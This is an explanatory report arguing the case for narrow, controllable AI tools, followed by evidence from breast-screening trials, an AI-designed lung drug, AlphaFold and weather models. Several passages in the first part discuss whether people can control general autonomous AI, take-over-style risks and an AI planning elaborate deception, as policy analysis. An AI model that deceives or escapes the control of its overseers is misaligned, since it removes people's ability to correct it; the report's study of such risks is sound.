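# Narrow, Controllable AI: The Case for It and What Makes a System Controllable

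## The proposal to build narrow AI tools

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, spotting a tumour on a scan or predicting the shape of a protein. Over the past fourteen years, a scattered group of researchers, campaigners and, more recently, company leaders has argued that developers should focus on such systems and hold off from building machines that match or exceed people at everything and act without supervision. Supporters hold that specialised tools can supply most of what people want from AI in medicine, science and business. They also hold that people can keep these tools under control, but that nobody yet knows how to control a general system that acts by itself.

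### The terms

Developers make a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, rather than by writing a list of instructions as they would for an ordinary program. They repeatedly nudge the numbers in whatever direction improves a score. For a network that labels photographs, the score might depend on the probability it gives to the right label. What the developers choose to score strongly affects how broad the finished system is.

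One of the fuller versions of the proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Aguirre ties narrow AI to predictability. A top chess program may find moves that no person could foresee, but it will only play chess, so its scope is predictable, like that of conventional software.

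General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task. ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, explain a clause in a lease, write code and describe a photograph. Its training began with predicting text. Doing this well takes many different abilities, which the system acquires during training, including some that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre therefore thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow, as some people have, on the ground that predicting text sounds like a single task.

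An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an assistant acts as an agent when it books a flight, pays for it and moves a conflicting meeting, rather than just recommending the flight. The difference is one of degree, because a system has more autonomy the less approval it needs at each step.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Here the term means AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Such a system would be like an employee who could do any job that people do by computer or telephone, as well as the best specialist in it, with nobody checking the work. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general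 intelligence?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a stricter definition, which requires that even organised groups of people be unable to compete with the AI in any domain of practical importance.

Tool AI serves a person's purpose under that person's direction and lacks at least one of the three properties of AGI. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, but a person still drives the car. Tool AI overlaps with narrow AI, but the two are not the same, since a chatbot that only answers questions is a tool but is not narrow. Much of the disagreement among the proposal's supporters comes from this difference.

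### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre draws the three properties as overlapping circles, and reads the letters A-G-I as standing for them. An appendix to the essay gives a test for each:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones.
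- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range.

Applied to five familiar kinds of system, the tests give roughly these results.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go | Low | Low | High |
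| Driverless car | High | Low | High, if it drives as well as a skilled person |
| Chatbot | Low | High | Low for GPT-4 (2023), high for later reasoning models |
| Coding agent | High | High | High, if it runs on a strong recent model |

Aguirre places the bidding bot and AlphaGo in one circle each, among the least problematic kinds of AI. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but a move on a board is not a complex action in the world. He treats the driverless car as narrow and autonomous, with two of the three properties, so it sits where two circles overlap.

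Aguirre rated GPT-4 as general but below expert level, and rated o3, a later OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering, as strong in intelligence. On the essay's companion site, Aguirre describes today's systems as highly intelligent and general, with limited autonomy.

Coding agents are hard to classify. Aguirre lists "advanced coding assistants" as Tool AI, and the label fits a program that suggests a few lines for a programmer to accept or reject. An agent that takes a description of a feature, edits the files, runs the tests and repeats until they pass is doing many-step work with little oversight. If the model inside it is general and at expert level, Aguirre's own tests put the agent in the centre of the diagram or at its edge. Both products may use the same model and differ only in the software around it. Because the autonomy test includes the words "could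 easily make it do so", even a plain chatbot is not clearly outside the autonomy circle.

Aguirre would prohibit only the centre, where systems are strong in all three properties, because people keep some advantage over a system that lacks one of them. People know in advance what sorts of thing a narrow system will do. With a passive system, a person stands between the output and any action. A system of middling intelligence may, he suggests, be capable enough to understand what people want but not to plan an elaborate deception. A system strong in all three properties gives people none of these advantages. It would also be the only kind able to replace people entirely, because that combination is what has so far set humans apart from software. The prohibition would still allow narrow systems of superhuman skill, capable question-answerers that take no action, and general systems at about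 human level.

He proposes tiered rules that stop slightly short of a ban. A system strong in one property would need no permission before training but might need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of harm falls below a set level) before release. A system strong in two would need registration with a national authority, a safety case and independent audits. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need government approval before training and, before release, a guarantee of bounded risk and a kill switch that nobody can remove.

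The proposal would ban outright any model that takes more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train, or 10<sup>20</sup> a second to run, until an international agreement lifts the cap. No system trained by March 2025 had reached the training limit. The proposal would also use liability law to discourage systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Their developers would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers who showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive would remain under the ordinary fault-based rules.

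A tool can still be dangerous. Aguirre says only that a tool "isn't inherently unsafe", and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can injure a careless user or be used to kill someone, but unlike a tiger, it has no inclinations of its own. He lists many harms that tools could cause in a world without AGI, such as helping someone make chemical weapons, impersonating people on a large scale, displacing workers, and tailoring persuasion to an individual's weaknesses. He would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. He also warns that the three properties tend to increase together, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people couldn't easily turn into an agent.

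### Who has proposed it, and what they would build

The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed a research non-profit that worked on the dangers of AGI. One of his objections, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the organisation neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He observed that Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, yet has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Tool AI* summarises his position as the view that AGI in the form of an agent is dangerous and that there is no need to build it. He wanted to avoid AI that acts, but his tool did not have to be narrow in what it knew, so long as it displayed its conclusions and left the next step to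 the user.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) shifts attention from the single machine to the whole collection of machines. He pictures AI as a growing set of services that each perform a task, and gives language translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe. Agents are one class of product among others, and he cautions against assuming that progress requires a single self-improving mind. Drexler's services are narrow in the sense that each has a specific task, but together they would be general and could in time cover nearly everything, including the development of new services.

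Aguirre's March 2025 essay draws on both. His Tool AI includes narrow systems, general systems that remain under close human direction, and composites of many limited parts, some AI and some ordinary software, that work together in ways people can follow. He would avoid AGI and superintelligence at least until developers can offer guarantees, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other fields where lives depend on the product.

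That November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a new team there in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He said it would build systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on autonomy. He rejected an "unbounded and unlimited entity" and expected his approach to bring "almost all the benefits" of AI without the most extreme risks. His main example is a medical superintelligence that diagnoses at expert level across all of medicine. In this report's terms, that system is narrow AI with superhuman skill, although medicine is a wide field compared with Go.

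But the first item on Suleyman's list of applications is an AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, and would adapt to each person's life. It is hard to see how such a companion could be narrow, and it would need some freedom to act in order to "get things done". So Suleyman mainly limits autonomy and open-ended self-improvement, and he tends to favor single-domain systems but does not require them.

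Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, proposes the strictest limit. At the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul in September 2026, he called for "useful narrow tools for specific problems", such as protein folding, and said they could still bring much of the financial and scientific gain (Viet Nam News, 2026). He thinks the trouble starts when a tool becomes an agent with access to somebody's email, bank account and passwords. A general agent can fail in many more ways than a narrow system, which usually fails inside its task, and the agent's developers may not be able to say how in advance. He objects to the "drop-in employee", a system that can learn and carry out many different jobs inside a company, which is similar to the companion that Suleyman promises.

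Yampolskiy would regulate narrow tools as little as possible when they harm nobody but the people who choose to use them. He would not allow superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it. He accepts that this amounts to a ban, because he believes that nobody can control something far more intelligent than themselves. He does not ask developers to withdraw existing systems, including general ones, but he wants them to stop racing to make those systems more capable.

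### The argument in premises

The five positions differ in what they would permit, but a common argument lies behind the recent ones:

1. Narrow tools can bring most of the benefit that people want from AI.
2. People can keep such tools under control.
3. Nobody can yet keep a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system under control.
4. Therefore developers should build the tools first, and leave the general autonomous systems until someone has shown how to control them.

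The large AI companies dispute the claim about benefit, though sometimes only through what they build. OpenAI's charter names AGI as its goal. DeepMind's stated mission is to solve intelligence "and then use that to solve everything else", an order that makes little sense if specialised tools would be enough. The companies hope to build machines that do the research themselves, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has likened to a country of geniuses. Aguirre replies that millions of human experts already exist and would do more with better tools. He thinks "we may lose surprisingly little", though he grants that cures for some diseases would come later and counts this as a real loss. Drexler claims more than the premise requires in a chapter of his report titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

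Both opponents and supporters of the proposal have questioned whether people can control the tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the organisation that Karnofsky was reviewing, replied to him in 2012 that a tool raises much the same problems of specification and safety as an agent. Drexler, a supporter, has a chapter on the "ample risks" of AI services, which could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. Aguirre, also a supporter, answers "a clear...maybe" when he asks whether society can manage powerful tools. He expects it to be possible with will and coordination, if the tools stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of early 2025.

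People disagree about whether general autonomous systems can ever be controlled. Yampolskiy thinks they cannot. Aguirre comes close to saying the same of superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors, but concedes that the formal results behind this view are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to the problem of control, and he invites rebuttals. The developers of frontier models are more hopeful and employ teams to work on control. Aguirre says their strategy is to have each generation of AI help align the next, that is, make it do what people want, which he thinks cannot work. Yampolskiy dismisses many of the laboratories' present safeguards as filters that block an output after the model has begun to produce it.

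A person could accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion, because it asks everyone to hold back. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one commenter imagined a future in which any student could afford the computing power for an AGI, and asked who would feel safe relying on a "gentleman's agreement" not to build one. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises a related worry. Suleyman concedes that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely than the kind he proposes. Aguirre's plan relies on caps that governments would enforce through the handful of companies that make advanced AI chips, rather than on voluntary restraint.

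## How narrow AI helps in medicine

Medicine has some of the best evidence on narrow AI because hospitals and regulators are used to running trials before they trust a new product. Breast screening is the clearest case. The software does one small step of an established process, and researchers in Sweden have followed more than 100,000 women to compare outcomes with and without it.

### From image to recall

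Breast screening looks for cancer in women who have no symptoms. Radiologists examine a mammogram, which is a set of X-ray images of each breast. If they see something suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. This takes a lot of work, although nearly all of the images show no cancer, and many countries have too few radiologists.

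Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the Swedish trial, MASAI, fitted software into this routine:

1. The software, Transpara, receives the images, normally two views of each breast. It is a neural network that its makers trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.
2. It gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The makers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations fall at each level.
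3. A threshold sorts the examinations. Those that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those that score 10 go to two.
4. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then reads them again with marks that the software has placed on suspicious spots.
5. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. They can take a difficult case to a meeting, where two of them decide together.

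The software produces a risk score and marks on an image. It can't recall anyone, but it influences who gets recalled. The researchers told the radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. And if a woman with cancer gets a score of 6, no second reader checks her images, though one might have spotted the cancer.

### Why a person makes the decision

Suppose that 1,000 women come for screening and 6 of them have breast cancer, which is close to what screening programmes find. Suppose also that a piece of software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the women who have cancer, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of the women who don't. Both figures sound good. On average, the results would be:

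| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.4 | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 944.3 | 944.9 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

The software raises about 5 true alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly one alarm in ten is true (5.4 ÷ 55.1).

Most alarms are false because the disease is rare, so even a small error rate among the many healthy women produces far more alarms than the few cancers do. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alarms only from 10% to 11%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 18%. If the same software examined 1,000 women at a clinic where 100 of them had cancer, it would raise 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three would be correct. A hospital can therefore learn little from a developer's accuracy figures until it knows how common the disease is among its own patients.

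If the software recalled women by itself, 50 healthy women in every thousand would have to come back for tests, and some would have a biopsy they didn't need. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the software would then miss more cancers. A radiologist can instead look at each flagged image and dismiss many of the false alarms. This works even if the radiologist is no more accurate than the software, as long as the two make different mistakes.

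Some narrow tools work without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. The case for a human decision is weaker for this system because a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary visit to an eye doctor.

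### The Swedish and German studies

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the software or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. The trial's main question took longer to answer because it concerned interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. These tend to have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, including the number of interval cancers.

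| MASAI | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the software, the radiologists found 76 more cancers, raised seven more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. A difference in detection that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists made every decision, so the sensitivity and specificity in the table describe radiologists using the software, not the software alone.

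The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had designed the trial to show only that AI would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers, and the trial showed this. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, also calls the reduction non-significant.

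The software helped radiologists find 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, with about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Some might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them harmed the women by leading to needless treatment, a problem called overdiagnosis. The European panel thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit, since most were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable reading, but Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

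All the readings in MASAI took place at one hospital unit, with one brand of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A German study, PRAIM, covered far more varied conditions. Its report, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites by 119 radiologists, who used machines from five manufacturers. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists who read their X-rays used an AI program from the company Vara. Some Vara employees co-wrote the study.

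Vara's program tags the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as normal. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these without help, and an alert appears only if the radiologist finds nothing wrong. The alert shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, the sites recalled 541 of those women, and 204 turned out to have cancer. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the one in ten in the made-up example. The decisions by radiologists and sites spared most of the other women a recall. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts correctly flagged cancer, but Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out by following the women for two to three years.

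Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures are estimates from a statistical model. In the raw counts, the difference in detection was smaller, at 6.4 with AI against 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4.

The model was necessary because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI program for each examination, and they could see its "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's program and then returned to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had a better zoom. This put more of the easy cases in the AI group. The model corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that could have fallen in either group. The same method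 showed almost no difference in a test comparison where AI could not have had an effect. That is reassuring, but the correction changed the results a good deal, and a randomised trial would not have needed it.

More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. So overdiagnosis is a more serious worry in PRAIM than in MASAI, where most of the extra cancers were invasive.

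PRAIM is also weaker evidence on workload. Eisemann and colleagues mention a 56.7% cut, but this is for a hypothetical setup in which no radiologist reads the examinations that the software tags as normal. In the study itself, radiologists using the AI program spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on those without the tag, although they might have read the easy ones quickly anyway. The radiologists also found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal, all of which would have been missed in the hypothetical setup.

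### A drug that AI helped to design

AI can also help in the early stages of drug development, years before patients receive a drug. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease that progressively scars the lungs, and existing drugs can slow it but not undo the damage. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used two AI programs to look for a new treatment. According to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), PandaOmics identified a protein for a drug to block, called TNIK, and Chemistry42 generated and refined a molecule to block it, the drug rentosertib. The work from finding the target to choosing a candidate for preclinical testing took roughly 18 months, according to the company's 2024 paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

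People then had to check both programs' suggestions in the ordinary way, with animal experiments and a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first trial to look for an effect in patients, a phase 2a trial that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, thought this might be the first peer-reviewed result of its kind for a drug whose target and molecule both came from generative AI.

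The trial's main purpose was to check safety, by counting the patients who had at least one adverse event. In the placebo group, 12 of 17 patients did, compared with 13, 15 and 15 out of 18 in the three rentosertib groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 ml in the group on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20 ml in the placebo group.

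An improvement would be good news because the disease normally gets steadily worse. But with only 17 or 18 people in a group, a few unusual patients can shift the average a lot. The 95% confidence interval ranged from a gain of 11 ml to 186 ml for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml for placebo. By a rough calculation from these figures, the two groups differed by about 119 ml, with an interval that just includes zero. The trial also compared three schedules on several measures of health, which made it more likely that one result would look good by chance. It lasted only 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that people live with for years.

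Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in a larger, phase III trial, which will compare rentosertib with a placebo over 52 weeks. The trial is due to include 320 patients at 47 centres in China, as Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reported, and will measure how fast they lose lung capacity. The lead investigator expects final approval three to four years after the trial's start, if all goes well.

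AI has shortened the early stages of drug development, but trials in patients take as long as ever. A far more general AI would face the same wait unless it could predict trial results well enough that regulators would be willing to skip some trials. Even if rentosertib succeeds, one drug cannot show that AI chooses better targets than biologists do. That would require comparing success rates across many drugs with AI-chosen targets and many with targets chosen by biologists.

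### When the tools or their users fail

AI built for a narrow task can still perform badly. Epic, a company whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, built a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent researchers had evaluated it. Sánchez summarises the evaluation that followed in 2021, of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

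The 12% figure is no worse than the one in ten in the breast-screening example. The model was poor because it raised so many false alarms and still missed most of the patients it was meant to find. Doctors and nurses had not noticed because they see alerts one patient at a time and seldom learn when the model has missed someone. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Such training addresses distribution shift, the difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The 2021 figures do not describe the newer version, but they show how long a weak tool can stay in use when nobody checks it.

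A tool can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial program that chose patients for extra care, using their past medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The program predicted costs well, but American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it passed over many Black patients who needed help. When researchers simulated a version that predicted illness directly, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 18% to 47%. A person reviewing the program's choices one by one would have had little chance of seeing the pattern.

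Radiologists often failed to catch wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The test was artificial, since 12 of the 40 suggestions that counted were wrong, far more than with a real product. But the result weakens the assumption that a radiologist will reliably overrule bad advice. It also supports the design of PRAIM's safety net, in which the radiologist formed an opinion before the software showed its assessment.

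The software can also mislead by failing to flag a cancer. In another small study, ten British radiologists and other screen readers assessed examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. MASAI suggests that the gains outweigh such losses in ordinary screening, where the software misses few cancers, but a woman whose cancer it misses may be worse off than she would have been without it.

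Doctors who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. The only direct evidence that Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software that highlights possible growths clearly helps while it is on. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 55% of patients with the software and 40% without it.

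Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after the centres had introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of six percentage points across 1,443 examinations.

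However, the study was not randomised, so the patients doctors examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. It also does not show whether the loss lasts. If the effect is real, it matters for control as well as health, because a hospital can safely switch a tool off only if its staff can still do the job without it.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The breast-screening programs are entirely narrow, taking in images and producing scores and marks. MAI-DxO, which Suleyman presents as a step towards medical superintelligence, is a different kind of system that diagnoses patients from written case descriptions. He writes that it solved 85% of the notoriously difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whereas human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order more expensive tests.

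Microsoft's researchers had published the details in June 2025. They turned 304 of the journal's cases into a step-by-step exercise. The person or system taking the test started with a short description of a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests one at a time before settling on a diagnosis. A language model held the full case file and released only what the test-taker requested. For comparison, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain worked through some of the same cases. They were not allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools.

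The 20% was the doctors' average, not the maximum that Suleyman's wording suggests. Doctors also don't work under those conditions, since they can look things up and refer patients with baffling symptoms to a specialist. The journal picks unusually difficult cases, so a high score on them doesn't measure how often a system would raise a false alarm about a rare disease among patients who mostly have common ones. Rarity causes the same problem in screening.

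MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose language models. Suleyman calls it an "orchestrator", and it makes a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose the next test. The version that reached 85% used OpenAI's o3, which Aguirre rated as strong in both generality and intelligence. On its own, o3 scored nearly 80%, so most of the system's skill came from the general model. The specialised part added a few points and helped keep down the cost of tests.

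This makes MAI-DxO poor evidence that narrow systems can match general ones. Suleyman argues that domain-specific systems pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". That is plausible for a network that can only score mammograms, but MAI-DxO is restricted to medicine by the instructions and software around a model that can also write code or draft emails. The system also acts as an agent, choosing a series of questions and tests to reach a diagnosis, though no real patient is questioned or tested.

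A high score for a system working alone is also weak evidence of how much it would help a doctor. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. All of them could use ordinary reference material, and some could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the doctors who could use it had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

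Sánchez suggests an explanation, which the trial did not test. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram in seconds by looking at that spot. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same thinking as reaching one independently, so it is hard for a doctor to know when to accept it over their own judgment. If he is right, narrow tools have the advantage that their answers are often small enough for a person to verify, which has little to do with how accurate the tools are.

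## How narrow AI helps in science and forecasting

Narrow AI has had some of its greatest successes on scientific problems where predictions are relatively easy to check. A laboratory can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the predicted one, and anyone with a thermometer can find out the next day whether a temperature forecast was right. A doctor, by contrast, often has no quick way to check a diagnosis that a program proposes.

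### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs attach to it. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape is much harder. They usually grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, or freeze the protein and image it with an electron microscope. Either method can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of such work, experimentally determined structures covered only 17% of the amino-acid positions in human proteins.

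Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, predicts the shape from the sequence:

1. A biologist enters the protein's amino-acid sequence.
2. The software searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up.
3. A neural network looks for positions that change together. If position 85 tends to differ whenever position 20 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change to one would spoil the fit without a matching change to the other.
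4. A second part of the network places the atoms in space. The result goes back in as input several times, which refines it.
5. The software outputs coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.
6. Biologists use the prediction to plan their work and, where the details matter, check it in the laboratory.

Earlier programs either copied the shape of a similar protein that biologists had already solved or tried to simulate the physics of folding. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes CASP, a contest in which researchers have compared such methods since 1994. The organisers hand out protein sequences while laboratories are still working out the structures, so nobody can look up the answers, and independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. Accuracy improved only slowly until 2016. The organisers rank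 teams by adding up their results across the proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have put more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold in a free database. DeepMind said in late 2025 that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used it. The effect on their research is harder to measure. In *Starting at Go*, an essay for a prize that AlphaFold's creators had won, Rothman (2023), a cell biologist at Yale, judged that AlphaFold had already sped up many areas of biology and medicine. DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This suggests that AlphaFold has added to laboratory work rather than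 replaced it, though some of the difference may exist because productive laboratories adopted it sooner.

AlphaFold works better on some proteins than others. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues ran it on nearly every human protein, it gave a confident prediction for 58% of the amino-acid positions, and a very confident one for 36%. Many of the remaining positions are in disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape, so biologists can take a low confidence score as a hint that a stretch is disordered. Proteins that work by switching between shapes are more of a problem. There are many of them, and AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one of their shapes, without the drugs, metals or other molecules that might cause a switch.

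Some of AlphaFold's confident predictions are also wrong. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with X-ray data. Many matched closely, but in others, even parts with very high confidence scores were distorted or pointed the wrong way. The predictions are often reliable enough for a biologist who wants to know roughly what a protein looks like, but a chemist fitting a drug into a small pocket of the protein still needs a measurement.

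### AlphaGenome

Most human DNA does not code for proteins, but parts of this noncoding DNA affect when and where genes are active, so it is hard to tell whether a mutation there matters. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGenome, another DeepMind model, which takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along it, in some cases letter by letter. The measurements include how active each gene is and where the cell cuts and rejoins the gene's RNA copy (splicing).

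A researcher can estimate what a mutation does by running the model on the normal and altered sequences and comparing the outputs. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* applies this method to variants that affect RHD, the gene behind Rh-positive blood, and also reports laboratory tests.

When DeepMind first released AlphaGenome in June 2025, it reported that the model had matched or beaten the best existing model in 24 of 26 tests of predicting a variant's effect. Many of those rivals were built for just one type of measurement, so it is impressive that a single model could match them. But this result only shows how AlphaGenome compares with other models, and even the best available model may still be too inaccurate to guide a patient's treatment. *AlphaGenome*, an article on using the model to interpret variants,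 notes that it is still difficult to predict how splicing differs between tissues.

### How AI forecasts the weather

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. This takes a supercomputer. An AI weather model contains no such equations. Its developers train a neural network on several decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of conditions around the world by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The network learns to predict each state of the atmosphere from the one before it. A forecast then works like this:

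1. A weather centre combines readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations into one estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, with values for temperature, wind, pressure and humidity across the globe.
2. The network takes this state and outputs the state some hours later.
3. The output becomes the next input, and the process repeats until the forecast reaches far enough ahead.

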